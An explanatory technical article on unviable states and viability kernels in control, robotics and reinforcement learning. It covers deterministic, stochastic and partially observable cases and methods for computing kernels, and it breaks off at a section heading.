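# States from which no policy can avoid failure

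## What does it mean that failure can no longer be avoided?

An unviable state of a controlled system is one from which every possible course of action ends in failure, though the failure may not have happened yet. *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of LaValle's textbook on planning, gives the example of a robotic vehicle driving at 100 km/h, two metres from a large wall. It has not hit the wall yet, but neither braking nor steering can prevent the collision. Similarly, once a walking robot has tipped too far, it will hit the ground however it moves its legs.

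Control theory, robotics and artificial intelligence all study such states, mostly under different names. They matter because a controller that only avoids failure from one moment to the next may end up in one, as Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) point out in *Safe Value Functions*.

### States, actions and policies

The state of a system is everything about it at one moment that, together with the actions taken, determines what it can do next. For a car on a straight road, position and speed are enough. Speed is needed because a parked car and a speeding car at the same spot can do very different things next. If there are moving obstacles, the state must also account for how they will move. Reif and Sharir's *Motion Planning in the Presence of Moving Obstacles* assumes that obstacles follow known paths, so it adds time to the state as a coordinate.

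An action is something that can be chosen at a given moment, such as the pressure on the brake. The system's dynamics determine the next state from the current state and the action. A policy, also called a controller in control theory, is a rule that assigns an action to every state. A trajectory is the sequence of states the system passes through when it follows a policy from a given starting state.

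The failure set contains the states that count as failure. Someone has to choose these states, and the mathematics places almost no restrictions on the choice. For a walking robot, Heim, von Rohr and colleagues (2019), in *A Learnable Safety Measure*, suggest all states from which it can no longer move its centre of mass, because it has fallen and cannot get up. For simplicity, they assume that a failed system must be reset or replaced. Massiani and colleagues likewise make the failure set absorbing, so a system that enters it never leaves. In other cases failure can be temporary, as when a room becomes too warm but can cool down again.

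### The viability kernel

The viability kernel is the set of all states from which at least one policy avoids the failure set for ever. In symbols, with X for the set of all states, F for the failure set and φ(t; x, π) for the state that the system has reached at time t when it starts in x and follows policy π:

V = { x ∈ X : there is a policy π such that φ(t; x, π) ∉ F for every t ≥ 0 }

A state outside V is unviable. Negating the formula shows that, under every policy, the trajectory is in F at some finite time. This time may differ between policies, so an agent in an unviable state can often postpone failure, sometimes for a long time. If time runs in steps and only finitely many actions are available in each state, there is a single number of steps within which all policies fail.

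The definition assumes that each action has one certain outcome, so it must be restated when chance, an opponent or hidden information is involved. It also allows a different policy for each viable state, but in discrete time a single policy can avoid failure from all of them. If a policy avoids failure from a viable state, the next state it reaches is also viable. Every viable state therefore has an action that leads to another viable state, and a policy that always picks such an action avoids failure from any viable state.

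Heim and colleagues use this property to define the viability kernel as the largest set of non-failed states in which every state has an action that keeps the system inside the set. Their example is a spaceship that hovers above the ground, where gravity grows stronger near the surface. The system has five states, and the ship can fire its thrusters at two levels or let itself fall. State 5 is the crash. States 1, 2 and 3 form the viability kernel. In state 4 the ship is still flying, but no choice of thrust prevents the crash.

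The word "largest" is needed because smaller sets can also satisfy the rule. In state 3, exactly one action avoids failure, and it keeps the ship in state 3, so state 3 by itself satisfies the rule. A controller that confined the ship to state 3 would be safe but far more restrictive than necessary.

### A car in front of a wall

A car is driving straight at a wall on a road too narrow for it to swerve. Its speed is v, its distance from the wall is d, and its brakes can slow it at a rate of at most a. Failure means reaching the wall while still moving, so a car that stops just as it touches the wall has not failed.

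At full braking the car stops after v/a seconds. Its average speed meanwhile is v/2, so it covers v²/(2a). No other use of the pedals stops it in a shorter distance. The state is therefore unviable when

v²/(2a) > d

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 400/16 = 25 m to stop. At 40 m/s it needs 100 m, because doubling the speed quadruples the stopping distance. A wet road that halves the deceleration doubles the stopping distance, to 50 m at 20 m/s. Viability therefore depends on both the state and the system's abilities, so one car may be able to stop in time at a speed and distance where another can't.

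Suppose the car is going at 20 m/s and is 24 m from the wall. If the driver holds the speed, the car hits the wall after 1.2 seconds; if the driver brakes fully, it hits after 2 seconds. The driver can still control when the car hits and at what speed, but can't prevent the collision. A planner that looked only one second ahead would find no collision on either course.

This is why the definition says "for ever". In *Avoiding Inevitable Collision States*, a survey of planning methods for robots with momentum, Bekris mentions a weaker standard called τ-safety, which guarantees no collision for τ seconds, but he does not accept it as safety. He follows the roboticist Thierry Fraichard's three criteria, which require a robot to take into account its own dynamics, the future motion of the objects around it, and an unlimited stretch of time. Planning models often include an action that ends the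 plan. LaValle excludes this action from his definition, since otherwise a planner could count as avoiding the wall by ending the plan just in front of it.

LaValle works out the same example for a particle of unit mass and a force of at most 1, which gives a stopping distance of v²/2. The unviable region lies on the side from which the particle approaches the obstacle. A particle moving away from the obstacle is safe at any speed. At low speed, the region is barely larger than the obstacle. For a driftless system, which moves only while a control is applied, the region and the obstacle are identical as long as the obstacle doesn't move.

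In two or three dimensions, the shape of the set of unviable states is harder to guess, because a robot may be able to swerve around a small obstacle even when it is too close to stop. LaValle also describes a small aeroplane that flies into a cave with a complicated network of corridors. If the plane cannot keep flying inside without eventually hitting a wall, every state in the cave is unviable. So is every state outside the cave from which the plane can no longer avoid entering, even though the air around it is clear.

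Besides momentum, moving obstacles can make failure unavoidable, and Bekris notes that they can do so even for a robot with simple dynamics. Several obstacles can together block every escape even when each alone would leave one open. A pedestrian in a narrow alley may be able to outrun one lorry coming from either end but have no escape when lorries come from both. The unviable set for several obstacles is therefore generally larger than the union of the unviable sets for each one.

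### A boundary with one direction

A system can pass from the viability kernel into an unviable state, but it cannot return without failing first. If it could, it could follow one policy back to the kernel and then another that keeps it safe, and so avoid failure forever. The state it started from would then be viable, which contradicts the assumption that it was unviable.

Bekris uses the same fact to infer that states are safe. Once a planner has shown that one state is safe, every earlier state with a collision-free path to it is also safe and needs no separate check.

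The words "without failing first" matter in this argument because, unless failure is final, a system may recover from it and get back to a state from which it can stay safe.

### The last avoidable mistake

A critical action is one that takes the system from a viable state to an unviable one. When time runs in steps, every trajectory that begins in a viable state and ends in failure contains exactly one critical action, because it must leave the set of viable states at some step and cannot return. Failure can still be avoided after every earlier action, but no later action can prevent it.

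Suppose the driver of the car chooses an action once every half second. At 20 m/s and 30 m from the wall, the state is viable because full braking needs 25 m. If the driver holds the speed for another half second, the car will be 20 m from the wall and still need 25 m to stop. Holding the speed was the critical action, although nothing visible happened and the same action half a second earlier might have been harmless. From there, the car hits the wall after about 1.4 seconds at full braking, or after 1 second if the driver never brakes. An investigator who looked only at what the driver did just before the crash would find full braking, which was the right action but came too late.

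In the cave, the gap between the critical action and the collision is much wider. The critical action is the last turn that commits the plane to the entrance, and the collision may come many corridors later. However well the pilot flies inside the cave, they can only delay it.

It therefore makes sense to classify state-action pairs as well as states. Heim and colleagues call a pair viable if the action leads into the viability kernel. An action taken from a viable state is critical if it leads outside the kernel. They measure how safe a state is by how many viable actions it has. State 3 of the spaceship example has only one, so any other action there makes failure unavoidable. An unviable state has none.

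A low number means that mistakes are easy to make, not that one has already happened. Bekris describes a similar warning zone from earlier work, the region of near-collision, where a vehicle will collide unless it acts within a certain short time. The car at 30 m can hold its speed for a quarter of a second before it reaches the 25 m limit, so it is in such a zone if the time allowed is a quarter of a second or more.

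### What an unviable state is not

A state can be impossible to leave, or impossible to return from, and still be viable, so the common term "point of no return" is misleading as a name for an unviable state. In state 3 of the spaceship example, the ship can never climb back to state 1 or 2, but it can hover where it is forever. LaValle gives a more familiar example, a car that cannot reverse and is in a dead-end alley. He treats the car as trapped, but leaves it out of the region of inevitable collision because it can stop and stay where it is.

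The distinction matters in practice because some methods for safe exploration require that a robot can always return to states it has visited. Heim and colleagues trace this idea of safety as ergodicity (roughly, that every state can be reached from every other) to Moldovan and Abbeel. This requirement would forbid state 3. That may be sensible for a rover that has to be recovered, but it is stricter than avoiding failure, and how much it hinders the robot depends on how many safe one-way moves the task requires.

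A state can be viable even if the goal cannot be reached from it. Heim and colleagues describe a walking robot whose way to a target is blocked by obstacles. The robot cannot complete its task, but it can stay upright. They add that in practice, the states from which a robot can reach its target are often the same as those from which it can avoid failure. This happens when the robot can get from any viable state to any other. The overlap makes it easy to forget that reaching a target and avoiding failure are separate questions.

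Failure under one policy is an even weaker condition. A car 200 m from the wall at 20 m/s will crash if its driver has fallen asleep, but its state is viable because it could still stop with 175 m to spare. Bekris reports that the set of states from which at least one plan leads to a collision is called the region of potential collision. For a car near a wall, this region includes a great many ordinary situations, since there is nearly always some way to drive into the wall.

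A state is unviable only if every policy starting from it eventually fails. One policy that demonstrably stays safe forever therefore proves that a state is viable, but proving that it is unviable requires an argument that covers all policies, as the stopping distance does for the car. Crashes alone, even under a thousand different policies, are not enough, because an untried policy might stay safe.

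### Names and history

The most general version comes from viability theory, which the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin began developing in 1976 and covered in his 1991 book *Viability Theory*. He was trying to express mathematically the title of *Chance and Necessity*, a book by the biologist Jacques Monod. He represented chance as a set of possible evolutions of a system and necessity as the constraints that the system must never break. The theory was meant for biology and economics as much as for engineering. Its central object is the viability kernel.

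Robotics researchers came to the idea by studying collisions. Bekris lists three names for collision-free states that inevitably lead to a collision. He traces "obstacle shadows" to a paper that Reif and Sharir presented in 1985, on how a body with limited speed can get past obstacles that move along known paths, and "region of inevitable collision" to a 2001 paper by LaValle and James Kuffner. Much of robotics adopted the third name, "inevitable collision state", from Fraichard and Asama's 2003 paper, *Inevitable collision states. A step towards safer robots?*. They define it as a state for which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the system follows, taking into account the dynamics of the robot and of both fixed and moving obstacles. The abstract of the 2004 journal version, *Inevitable collision states*, calls the concept novel. Similar concepts already had names, but the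 formal treatment of moving obstacles gave planners a definite condition to test for.

Later work in robotics changed what counts as failure. A robot that sees only part of an unknown, moving world cannot in general guarantee that nothing will ever hit it. *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* therefore guarantees only that the robot will be at rest if a collision happens, and introduces "braking" inevitable collision states, from which the robot cannot stop before colliding. The example of the car in front of the wall uses the same definition of failure.

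In automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that searches for sequences of actions leading to a goal, a dead-end is usually a state from which no plan reaches the goal. The walking robot that cannot get to its target would be in one. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy from rewards, the word was adopted for a state from which every course of action ends in an undesired final state. A dead-end in this sense is an unviable state that has not yet failed. In safe reinforcement learning, the viability kernel is also called the largest feasible set.

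| Name | Field | Where the definition differs |
|---|---|---|
| Unviable state | Viability theory, control | Any failure set. Massiani and colleagues include states that have already failed in the complement of the kernel; Heim and colleagues reserve "unviable" for states that have not |
| Obstacle shadow | Motion planning | Failure is a collision; Reif and Sharir study moving obstacles on known paths |
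| Region of inevitable collision | Motion planning | Failure is a collision; LaValle includes the obstacle region itself |
| Inevitable collision state | Robotics | Failure is a collision with a fixed or moving obstacle; the "braking" variant counts only collisions in which the robot is still moving |
| Dead-end | Planning | No plan reaches the goal, whether or not anything fails |
| Dead-end | Reinforcement learning | Every course of action ends in an undesired final state that the agent has not yet entered |

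Most of these differences disappear once we specify the failure set. The planning sense of "dead-end" is the exception, because a robot that stands safely in front of a locked door forever never reaches its goal but also never enters a failure state. A result about dead-ends from planning applies to unviable states only if never reaching the goal counts as failure.

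## How does the answer change with chance, opponents and hidden information?

When every action has one certain outcome, every policy fails from an unviable state. When outcomes can vary, "failure cannot be avoided" may mean that every policy fails whatever happens, that every policy fails with probability 1, or only that every policy might fail. These are very different claims, and published definitions do not always distinguish them.

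### Worst-case disturbances

Suppose the road in front of the wall is wet in patches, so that the car's maximum deceleration varies between 6 and 8 m/s² and the driver cannot predict how. At 20 m/s, the car needs 25 m to stop on a dry road and just over 33 m on a wet one. Full braking from 40 m away stops the car in time on any mixture of patches, while from 20 m away it never does. From 30 m away, the outcome depends on the patches.

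The robust viability kernel contains the states from which at least one policy avoids failure whatever the disturbance. The car at 40 m is in it. The cars at 30 m and 20 m are outside, although the one at 30 m may well stop in time. Being outside means only that, for every policy, some disturbance causes failure.

The definition also depends on who moves first. Li, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Infinite-Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, count a state x as viable if

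for every disturbance strategy φ there is a control sequence u that keeps the system within its constraints for ever.

A strategy φ turns the controller's sequence of actions into a sequence of disturbances. It must be non-anticipative, meaning that if two control sequences agree up to some time, the disturbances agree up to that time too. The disturbance can therefore depend on the controller's current action but not on its future ones. Li and colleagues call this a conservative setting because the controller acts first at every step.

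When there is an opponent, whether a policy can avoid failure may depend on the order of moves. Suppose a robot and a pursuer each choose one of two doors in every round, and the pursuer catches the robot if they choose the same one. If the pursuer sees the robot's choice first, it can catch the robot in the first round, whatever the robot's policy. If the robot sees the pursuer's choice first, it can escape forever. If they choose simultaneously and the robot tosses a coin, it survives each round with probability ½, and ten rounds with a probability of about 0.1%.

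Much of the work on computing unviable states either assumes worst-case disturbances or ignores disturbances. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) classifies 14 works by the noise they handle. Five handle none, and five handle only an adversarial disturbance. According to the survey, preparing for the worst case can make a controller excessively conservative. Worst-case analysis also requires a limit on how bad the disturbance can be, since no car is robustly viable on a road that might have no friction.

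### Surely and almost surely

The usual model of chance is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. In a finite Markov decision process, both sets are finite.

A drone with a damaged motor is hovering over rough ground. If it tries to land, it has a 90% chance of landing safely and staying safe forever, and a 10% chance of crashing. If it hovers for another minute, it has a 1% chance of crashing. Every policy carries some risk, but landing at once gives a 90% chance of never failing.

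Over open sea, where the drone can only hover, it survives k minutes with probability 0.99^k, which approaches zero as k grows. It therefore crashes almost surely, meaning with probability 1. This is weaker than crashing surely, because the drone could stay up forever, although the probability of that is zero.

In a finite model, the difference between "surely" and "almost surely" matters for failing but not for avoiding failure. Any failure follows a finite chain of possible transitions, and every such chain has positive probability. A policy that avoids failure almost surely therefore also avoids it surely, even if an opponent picks each outcome from the possible ones. Doyen and De Lara (2010), in *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming*, make the same point for a system with countably many possible sequences of disturbances, each with positive probability, where the kernel at a confidence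 level of 100% is the robust kernel. With continuous noise the two can differ, because an opponent could pick an exact value that has probability zero.

With chance, states fall into three groups. From a viable state, some policy never fails. From an unviable state, every policy fails with probability 1. From the remaining states, such as the drone's over land, every policy might fail, but at least one might also avoid failure for ever.

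The middle group is easy to overlook. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) defines the kernel as the states from which failure can be avoided almost surely, and adds that any state outside it leads to failure in finite time. That is true if the policy is random but the dynamics are deterministic. If the dynamics are random too, the drone over land is a counterexample, because it is outside the kernel but has a 90% chance of never failing.

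### Why exact probabilities do not matter in a finite model

In a finite Markov decision process, a state's group depends only on which transitions are possible. One can prove this by treating failure as final and working backwards from it to sort the states.

The viable states are those from which some policy is certain to avoid failure. To find them, we start with the failure set and repeatedly add every state in which each action has at least one possible outcome in the set. When no more states can be added, every remaining state is viable because it has an action whose outcomes all stay outside the set.

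Every action from a state added in some round can lead to a state added in an earlier round or to a failure state. Let p be the smallest positive transition probability in the model and n the number of states. Under any policy, the system then has at least a p^n chance of failing within n steps from such a state.

From some of the added states, it may still be possible to reach a viable state without passing through failure. These states form the middle group. The others can lead only to one another or to failure, so the same risk of at least p^n applies again every n steps.

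The last step uses a general bound. Suppose that, from every state the system can still reach without failing, every policy fails with probability at least ε within the next N steps. A system that has survived some number of such blocks survives the next one with probability at most 1−ε, and therefore

P(survival through k blocks) ≤ (1−ε)^k

which tends to zero as k grows. With ε = p^n and N = n, every policy fails almost surely.

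The argument requires only that p be above zero. If the drone over the sea has a one-in-a-million chance of crashing each minute instead of a 1% chance, it will last much longer, but it will still crash almost surely. For the drone over land, the exact probabilities determine its chance of survival but not the group it belongs to. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol, 2013) gives this robustness to errors in the transition probabilities as one reason to study such yes-or-no questions.

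This robustness does not extend to the modeller's choice of which events are possible. The landed drone is safe for ever only because nothing in the model can damage it. If the model includes a one-in-a-billion chance per minute that a tree falls on the drone, every state in the example becomes unviable.

### Unbounded noise

Many models add Gaussian noise, which is unbounded. If the safe region is bounded, a large enough disturbance can push the system out of it, whatever action the controller chooses. If the noise has constant spread, the chance of this may be tiny but never falls below some ε > 0. The bound from the previous section then applies to every state, so every state is unviable over infinite time.

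If ε = 0.001, the probability of surviving 1,000 blocks is at most 0.999^1000, or about 37%. For 10,000 blocks, it is at most about 0.005%.

This verdict can mean little in practice. In *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets*, Gao, Johansson and Xie (2019) model a room that should stay between 23 and 28 °C when it is 15 °C outside. Every minute, the controller can raise or lower the temperature by up to 2 °C, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C is added. They calculate that from any starting temperature in the range, the best policy has a more than 98% chance of keeping the room in range for 50 minutes.

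The range is ten standard deviations wide. Even if a controller could aim at the exact middle every time, the temperature would leave the range with a probability of about 6 in 10 million per minute. The chance of staying in range is therefore at most one half after about 2.3 years, and zero over infinite time. Under the infinite-time definition, a comfortable room is thus unviable, and so is a car that can no longer stop before the wall.

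Unbounded noise alone is not enough for this result, because the system may be able to retreat from danger. If a drone climbs so fast that its risk of crashing halves every second, from 1% to 0.5% and so on, its total risk of ever crashing is at most 2%, even though every second carries some risk.

If the noise is bounded, a system can sometimes survive for ever in a bounded region. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) studies systems with no controller, continuous dynamics and a closed, bounded safe region. It proves that some state has a positive chance of staying in the region for ever exactly when the region contains a robust invariant set, one that no possible disturbance can push the system out of. As in the finite model, the condition depends on which disturbances are possible but not on how likely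 they are. Gao and colleagues have a similar necessary condition for controlled systems, where some action must keep the state inside the set with certainty.

This makes the modeller's choice of cut-off very important. In one example, Gao and colleagues use ordinary Gaussian noise for short horizons but truncate it at 1.5 standard deviations for the infinite horizon. An ordinary Gaussian variable falls outside those limits about 13% of the time. If the real noise did too, the infinite-time guarantee would not hold.

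### A time limit and a tolerated risk

The usual way out is to ask for less. A finite-horizon probabilistic kernel contains every state from which some policy has a high enough chance of lasting until a chosen step T:

K(T, δ) = { s : for some policy, P(no failure up to step T) ≥ 1−δ }

Doyen and De Lara call this a stochastic viability kernel at confidence level β, where β is 1−δ. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues use such a kernel for robots that learn in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They explain that they cannot make statements about an infinite horizon because the noise is unbounded.

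Both T and δ are choices, and the kernel can be very sensitive to them. In Doyen and De Lara's example, a number must stay at −1, 0 or 1. At each step the controller must add or subtract 1. A disturbance then has a 1% chance each of adding or subtracting 1, and otherwise does nothing. The danger is at 0, where the controller must move the number to −1 or 1, and a disturbance in the same direction then pushes it out of range.

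They put the best chance of surviving 40 steps from 0 at about 67%. This seems to be a mistake, because their calculation usually leaves the number at 0 after a step in which the controller has to move it. Under the rules as stated, the chance is about 82%, and nearly the same from −1 and 1. The kernel therefore contains all three states at a confidence level of 80% and is empty at 90%.

A guarantee for T steps also weakens each time it is renewed. If the room stays in range for 50 minutes, which has probability 98%, the same guarantee applies to the next 50 minutes. Covering a day takes 29 such periods, so the guaranteed probability of staying in range all day is only about 56%. The true probability may be much higher, since the 98% must hold even from the worst starting temperature.

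The larger problem is that people may wrongly conclude that failure is unavoidable from any state outside the kernel. With δ = 5%, a state whose least chance of failing is 6% is outside, even though its best policy succeeds 94% of the time. Eisele and colleagues write that the complement includes all states for which failure within the horizon is "unavoidable with high probability". The complement does include those states, but the description is misleading because it also includes every state whose least chance of failing is between 5% and 95%. This does little harm in a safety filter that only has to keep a robot away from risk, but it would matter a great deal if an agent took being outside the kernel as proof that it could not avoid failure.

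| Kernel | A state is inside if | From a state outside |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | some policy never fails | every policy fails |
| Robust | some policy never fails, whatever the disturbance | every policy fails under some disturbance |
| Almost-sure | some policy has probability 1 of never failing | every policy has some chance of failing |
| Positive-probability | some policy has a chance above 0 of never failing | every policy fails with probability 1 |
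| Finite-horizon probabilistic | some policy lasts until step T with probability at least 1−δ | every policy fails by step T with probability above δ |

Only the deterministic and positive-probability kernels have a complement in which failure is certain, or certain up to an event of probability zero.

Once the kernel is probabilistic, a system can also enter it from outside. The drone hovering over land is outside the 95% kernel, but nine times out of ten it lands and is then inside. A system can leave the kernel through bad luck, even after a good action. A failure therefore need not contain exactly one critical action, and may contain no mistake.

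Another approach is to give each state a probability of failure instead of labelling it safe or unsafe. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the chance that the safest policy will ever break a constraint. They consider requiring zero risk too conservative, because in many states even the best policy may fail. However, they define the safest policy as the one with the lowest expected discounted sum of violations, weighted by severity. This can rank a policy with a 50% chance of a slight violation above one with a 10% chance of a severe violation, so the probability they report can be higher than the lowest one achievable.

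### Collision states among people

Robots in crowds face the same problem, because the test for an inevitable collision state requires the future paths of all obstacles and nobody knows where a pedestrian will walk. *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* (Althoff, Althoff and colleagues, 2010) points out that the test therefore has no definite answer. A robot that allowed for every possible movement would have to stop and wait far too often.

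A probabilistic collision state replaces the yes-or-no answer with the probability of a crash under the robot's best manoeuvre. It is calculated from the product, over successive short intervals, of the probabilities that the robot avoids the most dangerous obstacle. The crash probability is 1 exactly when the state is an inevitable collision state. Modelling people as stepping aside, rather than ignoring the robot, lowers the risk.

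Althoff and colleagues present the result as a lower bound on the crash probability because the method considers only the most dangerous obstacle in each interval. But multiplying probabilities over time treats successive intervals as independent, which can overestimate the risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an object whose exact position is uncertain stands in a robot's way throughout ten intervals. The chance of a crash is 10%, but the multiplication gives 65%. Their program can also overestimate the risk by missing an escape, because it considers only a limited set of braking manoeuvres.

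### When the agent cannot see its state

All the definitions so far let the policy depend on the true state. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the agent receives only an observation, which several states may share.

An agent may therefore be in an unviable state without being able to know it. A driver may not be able to tell whether the car's brakes work until pressing the pedal. At 20 m/s and 100 m from the wall, the car is viable only if they do.

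An agent that can't tell which state it is in may have no safe policy, even if every state it might be in is viable. Suppose a robot must go through one of two doors, and there is a pit behind one of them, but it doesn't know which. Wherever the pit is, the other door is safe, but no single policy is safe in both cases. If the robot can look through a window first, it can avoid the pit for certain. Walking past the window without looking may then be the critical action, even though the physical state is still viable afterwards.

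When information is hidden, viability depends on what the agent knows. Chatterjee and colleagues define the agent's belief as the set of states that fit everything it has observed and done so far. One can determine whether the agent can avoid failure for certain by treating each such set as a state of a fully observed system. This system can be much larger than the original, since 20 states already give more than a million possible sets.

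An agent that wants only some chance of surviving may need to remember more than the set of states it might be in. Suppose the pit changes sides after every round, and the robot observes nothing, not even whether it has fallen in. If the robot's choice depends only on the set of states it might be in, it soon fails, even if it tosses a coin each time. If it remembers its last choice and alternates between left and right, it survives forever with probability ½, provided the pit was equally likely to start on either side.

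Chatterjee and colleagues set out what algorithms can decide about such processes. Their results cover a broad family of objectives for endless runs, including avoiding final failure. For that objective, an algorithm can decide whether some policy succeeds almost surely, and whether some policy has a positive chance of success. Either decision may take time that grows exponentially with the number of states.

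Deciding whether a policy can succeed with more than a given probability is harder. For an agent that observes nothing, it may be guaranteed that either some finite sequence of actions reaches a goal with probability at least 99% or every sequence reaches it with probability at most 1%. Even then, no algorithm can decide in every case which of the two holds.

The same difficulty applies to survival. Suppose each step ends the run with probability ½, with safety and failure equally likely. Suppose also that the agent can stop at any time, and that stopping leads to safety if it is at the goal and to failure otherwise. An agent that never stops survives with probability ½. Stopping can improve on this exactly when some sequence of actions reaches the goal with probability above ½, so no algorithm can decide in every case whether the agent's chance of survival can exceed ½.

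With a fixed number of steps, a finite model has finitely many deterministic policies, so the question can always be answered by comparing them. But the number of policies grows very quickly with the number of steps.

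## How are unviable states computed when the dynamics are known?

When a system has finitely many states and actions, and each action has one certain outcome, a short procedure finds every unviable state. It first removes the failed states, then repeatedly removes every state whose actions all lead to removed states, until there are no more to remove. The remaining states form the viability kernel.

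### Trimming a finite system

The kernel for the five-state spaceship of Heim and colleagues can be computed by hand. The procedure first removes state 5, the crash. Every action from state 4 leads to the crash, so the first round removes state 4. States 1, 2 and 3 stay because each has an action that avoids the crash. In the second round, an action must also avoid state 4. State 3 has only one such action, which holds the ship at state 3, so state 3 stays. States 1 and 2 stay too, and the procedure stops with the kernel {1, 2, 3}. If the engine were too weak to hold the ship at state 3, the second round would remove that state as well, and a third round would have to check states 1 and 2.

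The states that remain are viable because each has an action that leads to another remaining state. From a state removed in round k, the agent fails within k steps whatever it does. It can last all k steps by always moving to the reachable state that was removed latest, so k is the longest possible time to failure.

To run the procedure efficiently, a program can keep a count of the actions not yet ruled out in each state. It then rules out each state-action pair at most once, so processing a million states with ten actions each takes about ten million operations.

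*Beyond Basins of Attraction* (Heim and Spröwitz, 2018) trims state-action pairs instead of states. It applies the procedure to two simple models of running, in which a body bounces on a springy leg. The state is the height of the body at the top of each hop, scaled by its total energy, and the action is the angle at which the leg lands. A run fails if the body hits the ground or reverses direction. On a grid of 800 by 800 pairs, almost every action that avoids failure on the next step also leads to a viable state. These models therefore have hardly any unviable states from which they could still take another successful step. By contrast, a crash can become unavoidable several seconds before a fast car hits anything, so how far in advance failure becomes unavoidable depends heavily on the dynamics.

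Computer scientists use the same procedure to solve safety games, in which a controller picks an action, an opponent picks one of its possible outcomes, and the controller wins if play never reaches an unsafe state. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) note in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that the viability kernel corresponds to the controller's winning region, so the unviable set is the losing region. If the opponent can choose among several outcomes, the rule for removing states is the same one used to classify states in finite Markov decision processes, and it gives the robust kernel.

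### A test for continuous systems

A car's distance and speed vary continuously, so a program cannot check its states one at a time. In 1942, Mitio Nagumo published a condition that involves only the boundary of a set. The version for controlled systems requires every state on the boundary to have an action that moves the system into the set or along its edge. If the set is closed and the dynamics meet some mild conditions, the system can then stay in the set forever.

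The car that brakes at up to 8 m/s² could be subject to any of three rules for how far it must stay from the wall. At 20 m/s the rules require 12.5 m, 25 m and 50 m, and each distance grows with the square of the speed. Suppose the car is travelling towards the wall at 20 m/s and is exactly at the required distance, on the edge of the permitted set. Braking fully lowers its speed, which reduces the required distance. Under the 12.5 m rule, the required distance shrinks at only 10 m/s while the actual distance shrinks at 20 m/s, so the car leaves the set even with full braking. Under the 25 m rule, both distances shrink at 20 m/s, so the car stays on the edge. Under the 50 m rule, the required distance shrinks at 40 m/s, so the car moves further inside the set.

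The sets described by the second and third rules both satisfy Nagumo's condition, but only the second is the whole viability kernel. The condition can confirm that a proposed set is safe, but it doesn't find the set or show that it is the largest safe one.

In 1994, Patrick Saint-Pierre published an algorithm that approximates the kernel itself. It replaces continuous time with short steps and the state space with a grid of points, then trims the grid as in the finite case. A step from one grid point almost never ends exactly on another, so plain trimming would remove nearly every point. The algorithm therefore keeps a grid point if some step from it ends within a small distance of a surviving point. As the grid spacing and the time step shrink together in the right proportion, the computed set approaches the true kernel.

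At any fixed resolution, however, the ball lets the simulated system make moves that the real one cannot. If it allows an error of 10 cm in every step of 0.1 s, the simulated car can in effect drift back from the wall at 1 m/s, so some unviable states may survive the trimming. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (Tabbara, Badr and Sibai, 2025) points out that grid algorithms for viability kernels typically give guarantees only in the limit. For discrete-time systems, there may be no guarantee that the computed kernel contains the true one or lies inside it.

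### The safety value

Trimming sorts states into two groups but does not tell how close a state is to the boundary between them. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes a number for each state instead. It starts from a function l(x), the signed distance from state x to the failure set, which is positive outside the set and negative inside it. The safety value is

V(x) = sup over controls of inf over times t ≥ 0 of l(x(t))

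Each possible course of action produces a trajectory, and the safety value is the largest of the smallest distances to failure along these trajectories. (Strictly, these are a supremum and infima, since the system may approach the extreme values without reaching them.) A positive value means that the system can keep a margin forever, and a negative value means that it must eventually enter the failure set. The boundary of the viability kernel lies where the value is zero.

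For the car, let l be the distance d to the wall, and treat the wall as a line that the car can cross, so that l becomes negative behind it. Full braking keeps the smallest distance as large as possible, which gives

V = d − v²/(2a)

A car travelling at 20 m/s needs 25 m to stop. Its safety value is 5 m when it is 30 m from the wall, because it can stop with 5 m to spare, and −1 m when it is 24 m away, because it is 1 m short of the distance it needs.

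In most systems nobody knows the best course of action beforehand. The safety value then has to come from an equation that relates each state to its neighbours:

0 = min{ l(x) − V(x), max over u of ∇V(x)·f(x, u) }

Here f(x, u) is the rate at which the state changes under action u, and ∇V is the gradient of the safety value, which gives the direction and steepness of its fastest increase. Their dot product is the rate at which the safety value changes as the system moves.

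The first term is the present distance to failure minus the smallest distance from now on under the best policy. It can't be negative, because the minimum includes the present. If it is zero, the system will never get closer to failure under that policy than it is now. If it is positive, the system will get closer later, and the second term must be zero. The best action then keeps the safety value constant, and any worse action lowers it.

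For the moving car, the first term is v²/(2a), which is positive. The second is −v + vu/a, where u is the deceleration. It reaches its maximum of zero at full braking, so the equation holds. With lighter braking, the second term is negative and the margin shrinks.

If there is a disturbance, the equation uses the disturbance's worst value inside the maximum over actions. With a time limit, the safety value also depends on the time remaining, and the second term gains the value's rate of change over time. The states with a negative value then form the backward reachable tube. The car at 24 m takes two seconds to crash under full braking, so it is outside the tube for a limit of one second but inside it for any limit above two seconds. As the limit grows, the tube grows towards the full unviable set.

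Conventions differ between authors. In their survey, Ganai and colleagues start from a cost that is zero in every state without a violation and positive otherwise, so a positive value marks an unviable state. Every viable state has the value zero, so the value does not measure its margin.

A discount factor has a similar effect. It gives later distances less and less weight, so the discounted distance shrinks to zero along every trajectory that never fails. Every viable state would then have the value zero, and no positive bound could certify it as viable. Tabbara and colleagues therefore use no discount when the task is only to avoid failure.

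The safety value often has kinks, for example where swerving left and swerving right are equally good. It has no gradient at these kinks, so mathematicians use a weaker notion of solution, called a viscosity solution, which still identifies the correct function.

### The price of a grid

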